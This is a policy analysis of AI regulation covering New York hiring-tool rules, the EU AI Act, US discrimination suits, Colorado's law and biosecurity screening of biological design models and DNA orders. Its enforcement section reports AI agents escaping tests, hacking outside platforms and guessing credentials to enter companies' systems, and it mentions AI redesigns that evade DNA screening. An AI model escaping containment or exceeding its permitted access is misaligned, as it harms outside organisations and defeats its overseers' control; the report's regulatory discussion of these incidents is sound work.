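The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, helped by more money and staff. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated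 employment tools affect employees. But the three-part test gives employers as much room as before, and even with tougher enforcement the department will still have to prove how much weight a manager gave to a score.

A fairly simple fix would be to require employers to record their reasons whenever they decide a hiring tool is exempt. Europe has a version of this requirement.

### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

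The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, credit, law enforcement and employment. The employment section covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications, evaluates candidates, helps to decide on promotions and dismissals, allocates tasks or monitors workers. The European list is therefore wider than New York's, and does not depend on whether a score outweighs an interview.

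The Act divides the work between the provider, usually the software vendor, and the deployer, here the employer.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check training data for bias, write technical documentation, design for human oversight, assess conformity and register the system | Train and assign people to oversee the system, and tell workers and their representatives about it |
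| During use | Monitor performance, report serious incidents and correct faults | Follow the instructions, check that input data suit the purpose, keep logs and tell applicants that the system is involved |

A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the European Commission's AI Office supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

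Under the EU rules, however, providers can generally assess their own hiring software. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only some biometric ones, such as those for recognising faces, need an outside assessor. New York requires an independent auditor, but only to calculate a few ratios. An ideal scheme would probably combine the EU's broader requirements with New York's use of an independent auditor.

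Providers also have some discretion over whether the rules apply. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory job, such as sorting files into folders, and poses no significant risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as most software that scores candidates does. A provider claiming the exemption must write down its assessment, enter the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. This gives regulators a list of exempt systems to check, which New York's department lacks.

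The focus on use also helps with general-purpose models. An employer who pastes résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five has put a general tool to a high-risk use. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can become responsible for the provider's duties. Many employers would struggle to meet them because they know little about how the model works. New York's ratio is easier to apply, since an auditor can compare how often a chatbot selects people from different groups without knowing how it was trained.

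### Why Europe postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

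In the amendment's preamble, lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, so companies lacked detailed guidance on how to comply with broad duties such as managing risk. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act requires. Supporters argue that enforcing the duties anyway would have raised costs without much benefit, because companies would have had to guess what counted as compliance and countries might have judged those guesses differently.

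Critics answer that the institutions' lateness harms job applicants. Employers already use the software, and people whom it treats unfairly will wait another 16 months for protections that the EU enacted in 2024. The delay also rewards companies that did not prepare.

The transitional rules strengthen the critics' case. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the provider does not significantly change the design. A vendor that launches a résumé ranker in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. Hiring software changes often, so many vendors will eventually lose this exemption, but it gives them a reason to postpone improvements.

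The Commission had proposed to make the new start date depend on when standards and other support were ready. The final text sets fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This was probably the better choice, because a deadline that waits for standards gives the companies that help write them a reason to work slowly. But if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same argument in 2027. A short delay was reasonable given how little was ready, but the exemption for existing systems is harder to defend.

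The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers such as employers, under strict safeguards and only where necessary, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the extension among the main changes. It might improve audits by reducing the gaps in the data that spoiled so many in New York, although applicants could still decline to state their ethnicity.

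### Discrimination suits against employers and vendors

American discrimination law doesn't mention hiring software but still applies to it. The law covers disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case over algorithmic hiring bias, involving a system that automatically rejected older applicants. The audits required by Local Law 144 would not have exposed that system, because they don't test for age bias.

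The most important pending case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and received no offers. He sued Workday, not the employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But it found that Workday could be the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

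This reasoning applies to the vendor, which New York's law leaves out, and it makes very large cases possible because one vendor screens applicants for many employers. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

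Workday has contested the case at each stage. According to HR Dive, the company argued in January 2026 that the federal age law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact, as two appeals courts have held. It also argued that California's law did not protect people in other states applying for jobs outside California. But the judge, Rita Lin, found that Workday could face claims over conduct at its California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

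Unlike an audit under Local Law 144, a lawsuit lets the plaintiff demand internal documents and lets a court award compensation. The prospect of losing also gives vendors a reason to fix their products before anyone sues. But lawsuits are slow. Mobley sued in February 2023, and more than three years later the parties were still arguing over which laws applied. Applicants must also suspect discrimination before they can sue, so a duty to disclose the use of software would make existing law more useful.

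Two states have combined the approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in employment as a civil rights violation if it has a discriminatory effect or if employees aren't told about it. The state also forbids using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, but as of June it had postponed its detailed rules on the notices. Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices but no audits. Cunningham and Witt point out that courts there may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a legal reason to run tests, whereas in New York the results may only be used against them.

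### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado came closest to adopting the European approach. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in hiring and in areas such as housing and health care. It would also have required yearly impact assessments. The law never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

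Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and one of its sponsors, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies must instead keep records and tell people when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

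The phrase "materially influence" could recreate New York's problem by letting companies decide for themselves that their software matters too little to be covered. Colorado has stronger means of checking, though. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and the required records should give investigators something to examine. The law also voids contract clauses that make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a vendor cannot use its standard contract to make an employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

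## Biological design models: narrow systems with catastrophic risks

Biological design models learn patterns from data on proteins, DNA or other molecules, and then predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. Like résumé rankers, they are narrow systems. A biased résumé ranker can treat thousands of applicants unfairly but cannot cause a pandemic, whereas some biological design models might help someone cause one. Smith, Rose and colleagues call these models "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*.

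### What the models do

Scientists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string made from four letters, one for each kind of nucleotide. Many biological models learn by predicting missing letters in these strings, a form of self-supervision. Researchers can use such models to design proteins that bind to a virus, and some groups have already done this for influenza and for the virus that causes COVID-19. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* suggests that such proteins could lead to new treatments and better ways to detect pathogens. Researchers have also used Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the working viruses differed so much from known ones that they would count as new species, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

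Governments worry that someone could use the same abilities to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants stressed that chatbots could help people with little training, while others thought design tools might "raise the ceiling" on what experts can do. To find out which tools matter most, the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 raised high concern and another 15 needed case-by-case review. More than 60% of the high-concern tools are open source, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026).

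These ratings describe what a tool could contribute to misuse, not how likely an attack is. Peppin et al. (2025) consider much of the research on AI and biological risk immature and speculative. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and a design is useless without the skill and equipment to make it. The case for acting now therefore rests mainly on how large the harm could be.

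### Why the usual triggers miss them

A university laboratory that publishes a protein model usually sells nothing and makes no medical claim, so the FDA has no device to review. The eight areas in Annex III of the EU's AI Act do not include protein design. Rules for the largest developers also don't cover these models, because universities produce the vast majority of the publicly documented ones.

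Training compute is also a poor trigger. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Those whose training compute it could estimate used between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Even the largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth of the compute of a frontier language model. Epoch AI also found that progress seems to depend more on good data than on compute, and suspects that compute may matter even less for the abilities most relevant to misuse.

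President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. On Epoch AI's figures, even the lower threshold would have covered only the very largest biological models.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the reporting threshold lapsed with it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) explains that the revocation also cast doubt on a framework for checking DNA orders, which the White House had issued under the executive order in April 2024. In May 2025 Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months.

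### Controls on the models themselves

Developers could test their models for dangerous abilities before release, as the leading chatbot companies do. Few developers of biological models do this. Epoch AI's survey included some frontier language models, which account for most of the good practice it found.

| Share of models in Epoch AI's survey | |
|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
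| Test for risky abilities before release | 2.3% |
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, frontier language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |

The last figure amounts to about 17 models. It may be too low, since Epoch AI counted only safeguards that developers had documented. But it may also overstate how well the models are protected, because Epoch AI did not check whether the safeguards worked. Many of the models Epoch AI examined probably need no safeguards because they would not help an attacker.

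Even a careful developer of a biological model has fewer ways to prevent misuse than a chatbot company. A chatbot can refuse a request that sounds malicious, but a biological model receives a sequence or a target shape and returns another sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such models do not represent intent and cannot refuse. The developer therefore has to control who uses the model or what it learns.

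Under managed access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives access only to approved users, so it can watch for misuse and cut users off. But only 3.8% of the models in the survey are available solely through a controlled programming interface. About 58% come with public code for running them, and 23% come with public weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), which nobody can recall once other people have copied them.

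Removing sensitive data is more compatible with open release. The developers of Evo 2 and of the public version of ESM3, a protein model, left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data. But someone with the weights and the missing data can train the model further and recover the ability. Related organisms also share much of their biology, so a model might learn about dangerous viruses from harmless ones. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* treats the extent of this transfer as an open question. If the transfer is large, withholding data would inconvenience researchers and achieve little.

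### Screening DNA orders

A model's design is only text until someone makes the molecule. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known "sequences of concern" (stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins) and check that the customer is a legitimate researcher. These checks apply whether the customer used Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook, so regulators do not have to decide which models are dangerous.

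IFP's report, written by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argues that DNA synthesis is the best place to intervene. They and their partners assessed more than 200 alternatives, including controls on laboratory equipment, and found none as promising. Only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, so its staff are hardly neutral, but the small number of suppliers is a real advantage.

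Screening achieves little if only a few companies do it. Suppose companies that screen stop 90% of dangerous orders, and a malicious buyer chooses a company at random. If 20% of companies screen, the buyer succeeds 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. If 80% screen, this falls to 28%, but a buyer who can try three times without consequences still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Companies therefore need to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. Sentinel Bio's more detailed model, which includes deterrence and arrests, also shows little benefit at low coverage and rapid improvement once more than 50–60% of companies screen.

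Actual screening falls short of this. A 2025 study suggested that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Its methods were controversial, but according to IFP, several unpublished tests support the general conclusion. Some companies that claimed to screen did not do it well enough.

The screening software is in better shape. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their partners showed that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that screening tools failed to recognise them. The tools' makers then patched the software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) tested four patched tools on fragments of 5,505 proteins, mostly AI redesigns, and of 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools were robust down to fragments of 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better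 than chance, scores for 50-nucleotide fragments ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the tools work. The researchers used only redesigns that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length, and several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. They also expect screening based on similarity to known threats to become less effective as design models improve. Current models seem largely unable to produce working proteins that look different enough to escape this screening. Replacement tools that predict what a sequence does are not ready for use.

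### The rules in the United States, Britain and Europe

The White House's new policy, published on 5 November 2026, requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers certified their own compliance. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will verify the screening tools and test them with mock attacks. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that health and agriculture officials will keep the public list of approved suppliers.

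| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | National policy, in full force from October 2027 | Guidance from October 2024 | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| Who is covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | All suppliers and users, voluntarily | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| Who checks | NIST and other federal agencies | Suppliers themselves | Member states, through audits |
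| What happens on failure | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | No comparable penalty | Fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |

The American policy leaves a large gap because it covers only federal grantees. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. NTI, an American security organisation, notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. It wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier.

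The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use, which the policy only encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do the work in time.

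These rules resemble airport security more than the approval of a diabetes app. Suppliers check identities, search for dangerous items and report suspicious cases to the FBI, while NIST tests whether attackers could evade these checks. Hiring software is just as narrow but needs nothing similar. The severity of the possible harm justifies involving security institutions in the case of biological design models.

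### Would restrictions slow medicine?

Many of those who would have to comply with controls on biological models are academics studying diseases or developing drugs. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, argues that managed access would obstruct anyone who wants to improve or build on a model, and would cost more than most academic groups could afford. Developers often build on existing models. In Epoch AI's survey, they had adapted 253 of the 1,196 models from earlier ones, including 58 from a single family of protein models, ESM-2.

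One reply is that an attack would be much worse for science than any safeguard. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that a deliberate pandemic would almost certainly lead to "draconian research restrictions". The prediction is plausible, but it supports only safeguards that would help prevent an attack.

A better reply is that screening doesn't restrict the models. Scientists can share and modify them freely, and are checked only when they order DNA. Software to compare sequences is already free. Checking customers costs more, but IFP's report cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. A typical gene-length order costs $70–$210. The report also cites a British analysis which found that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. That ratio must depend heavily on a guess about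 how likely a deliberate pandemic is, but the costs are fairly certain and small.

Companies that would bear these costs also support a mandate. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Large manufacturers may have mixed motives, since they can absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals, as Mehta and Hopkins warn. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who welcomes the American policy, still expects it to add greatly to the workload of university biosafety staff.

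The scientists' objection is convincing against managed access for ordinary protein models, but much weaker against screening DNA orders. A reasonable compromise would be to screen every order and control only the few models that raise serious concern, such as the 13 in RAND's index.

### When general-purpose models use the tools

Biological design models have so far required considerable expertise, which has limited who could misuse them, but that protection may be weakening. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents built on language models can carry out the first steps of working with these tools. A narrow model that is safe enough when only a few specialists can use it could become more dangerous when a general-purpose model can operate it for anyone.

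Screening may also become less reliable. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Sentinel Bio, 2026) says that, because of new laboratory techniques, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and that many current procedures may need further patches to cope with AI agents. Sentinel Bio still supports screening, but says it would give it lower priority if it stopped working well enough. It is also starting to look at other physical checkpoints, such as contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

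The agents do offer one new place to intervene, because the company that runs an agent can refuse a dangerous request or report the user, which a design model cannot do. This will not stop someone who runs an openly released agent on their own computers, so governments would still need the checks on DNA.

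## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties for hiring software depend on what the software is for. A separate chapter sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, whatever customers later do with those models. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

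### Two levels of duties

A general-purpose model usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. One company trains it, often on chips rented from another. A third may fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialized material such as legal documents, and a fourth may build the fine-tuned model into an app for law firms. The app's maker may know little about how the model was made.

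The first level of duties is mostly about moving information along this chain. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and show it to the AI Office on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The copyright policy and summary requirements apply to all providers, as OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, notes. A company that thinks its supplier's documentation is inadequate can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

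The second level covers models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do damage across the EU. Their providers must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and hacking. Unlike the maker of a diabetes app in the United States, a provider does not need a regulator's approval before release.

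The Act presumes that a model belongs in the second level if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the second level, based on criteria such as its test results or number of business users. It can also change the threshold.

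### Estimating training compute

A common estimate for language models is

C = 6ND,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from how training works. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 per parameter per token.

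In some models, only part of the network works on any given token. N then counts only these "active" parameters.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens (D) | 15 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Compared with the threshold | 0.63 times | 12 times |
| Presumed systemic risk? | No | Yes |

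The smaller model's figures are close to those Meta published for the larger version of Llama 3 in 2024. It would cross the threshold with 24 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion, although nobody would expect it to suddenly become dangerous at that point.

The formula also omits compute spent on fine-tuning and on generating artificial training data, which should count toward the total according to the Act's preamble. A developer whose estimate comes to 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> could therefore still exceed the threshold.

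Compute also helps determine who counts as a provider. As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but its duties are limited to its changes. For the larger model in the table, a third is 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than almost any customer would use.

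### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how a company should "assess and mitigate" a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask other companies for more information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI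 Office Actually Have?*).

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risks. It has to consider at least four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.

For each risk, the company describes how the harm could happen, tests the model for the relevant abilities and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It should then send the AI Office a Model Report with its reasoning and results, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The company must also report serious incidents quickly, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

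The obvious weakness is that each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. A medical device maker also proposes its own pass mark in a change control plan, but the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. The Code's main check on a company's judgement is outside testing. A signatory must generally bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that its model is similar to one already found safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. Christoph says few people are able to assess frontier models, so the second exception could matter a good deal. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about how qualified and how independent these evaluators need to be.

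### Models that companies use internally

AI companies use their newest models internally for months before release, for example to write code and run experiments. Such a model could do harm even if no outside customer ever uses it.

The Code covers part of this period. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and run lighter tests at chosen points during development. Their security measures must address threats from insiders and the possibility that a model copies itself out of the company's computers. But the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market, so the AI Office might know little about a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use.

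It is also unclear whether the Act itself applies before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. The preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes in some circumstances, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Courts can use the preamble to interpret the Act, but it cannot override the articles.

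The Commission takes the broad view. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori pointed out that the Act is a product law, and that product laws cover things that companies place on the market or put into service.

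The Commission's reading is better policy, because a model can break into someone's computer as easily before its release as after. But a company challenging that reading in court would have a reasonable argument based on the text.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has three main powers, which Christoph describes as escalating. It can demand documents and information. If that information is insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can access the model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

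The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, the same as for high-risk systems. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. A company that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model can be fined up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. This lower limit could tempt a company with something serious to hide to refuse, although refusing probably wouldn't reduce the AI Office's suspicion.

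Many cases will probably end in a settlement. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. European competition authorities have long settled cases this way. It is quicker than litigation, provided the promises are specific enough to check.

The detailed procedure is still in draft. The proposed rules would give the AI Office five years to fine a company, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could see the evidence against them only through outside advisers.

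### The first four months of enforcement

The new powers arrived amid reports that AI models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

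On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv reported in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

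The Commission's language became sharper on 11 September, when its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission also admitted that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

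OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report, that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed as a result.

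These questions are sensible, but ideally a regulator would not have to ask them after the event. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高. Lawyers have also argued that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Office's authority, Constantin reports. If they are right, OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to resist the most important part of the investigation.

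A recall would not necessarily help either. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit would rather regulators spell out what they might require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

The AI Office is cautious partly because it is short of staff. It had 145 people in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

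The Commission also faces political pressure. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the leading developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke a trade dispute. Civil society groups want the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of these groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

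Four months is not long for a new regulator. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against several large platforms within the first year but fined none of them. The missing report about RubyGems looks like the best early test of whether the AI Office is serious about enforcement. The case raises the difficult question of how the rules apply to models still in testing, but a reporting duty has little effect if companies can ignore it without consequences.

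### Who supervises the finished product

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the system's provider or a company in the same group. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI model it runs on. If an unrelated company builds a tutoring app on the same model, a national authority normally supervises the app.

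Orrick says the AI Office is also responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For the systems under its authority, it receives reports of serious incidents and can inspect companies remotely or in person. When it finds a breach, it can make the company pay for the investigation. National authorities keep a role in law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

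It makes sense for one supervisor to oversee both the model and the product, because the software around a model can greatly change what it does, as GPT-6 Astra's test results showed. A regulator who saw only one of them could easily miss this effect.

Under this arrangement, however, the AI Office would supervise a résumé ranker built on Gemini if Google sold it, while, oddly, a national authority would supervise an identical product sold by a small company. Many national authorities were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their point of contact, according to 高. The new work also stretches the AI Office's small staff further.

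### The case against regulating models

Wang and colleagues think a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation, partly because it has too many uses. A single law can sensibly cover lending, hiring and tenant-screening programs because they raise similar worries about fairness and transparency, but general-purpose models have no such common problem. A rule for the model has to ignore the details of each use, which leaves little to regulate except technical properties such as size and training compute. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

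A model is also hard to test because it has no defined task, and the customer can change its behaviour after the developer's tests by fine-tuning it or just giving it different instructions. Even an entirely accurate Model Report could therefore contain little information about the law firm's app.

General-purpose models also raise legal questions that narrow systems seldom did. They can reproduce copyrighted work, attribute invented quotations to real people and imitate voices for use in fraud, and they might help someone make a weapon. Each of these problems has its own laws and experts, and Wang and colleagues doubt that one overarching AI policy can handle them all. The AI Office's first requests covered both copyright and cybersecurity, which gives some idea of the range of expertise it needs.

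The long supply chain makes it hard to decide who is responsible. Under American product law, a supplier of parts is generally liable only if the part itself is defective or the supplier takes a substantial role in fitting it into the product. This rule works for a car's brakes because an engineer can remove and examine them, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. If the law firm's app gives disastrous advice, a court may have to work out which company's training caused the error, which would be slow and expensive.

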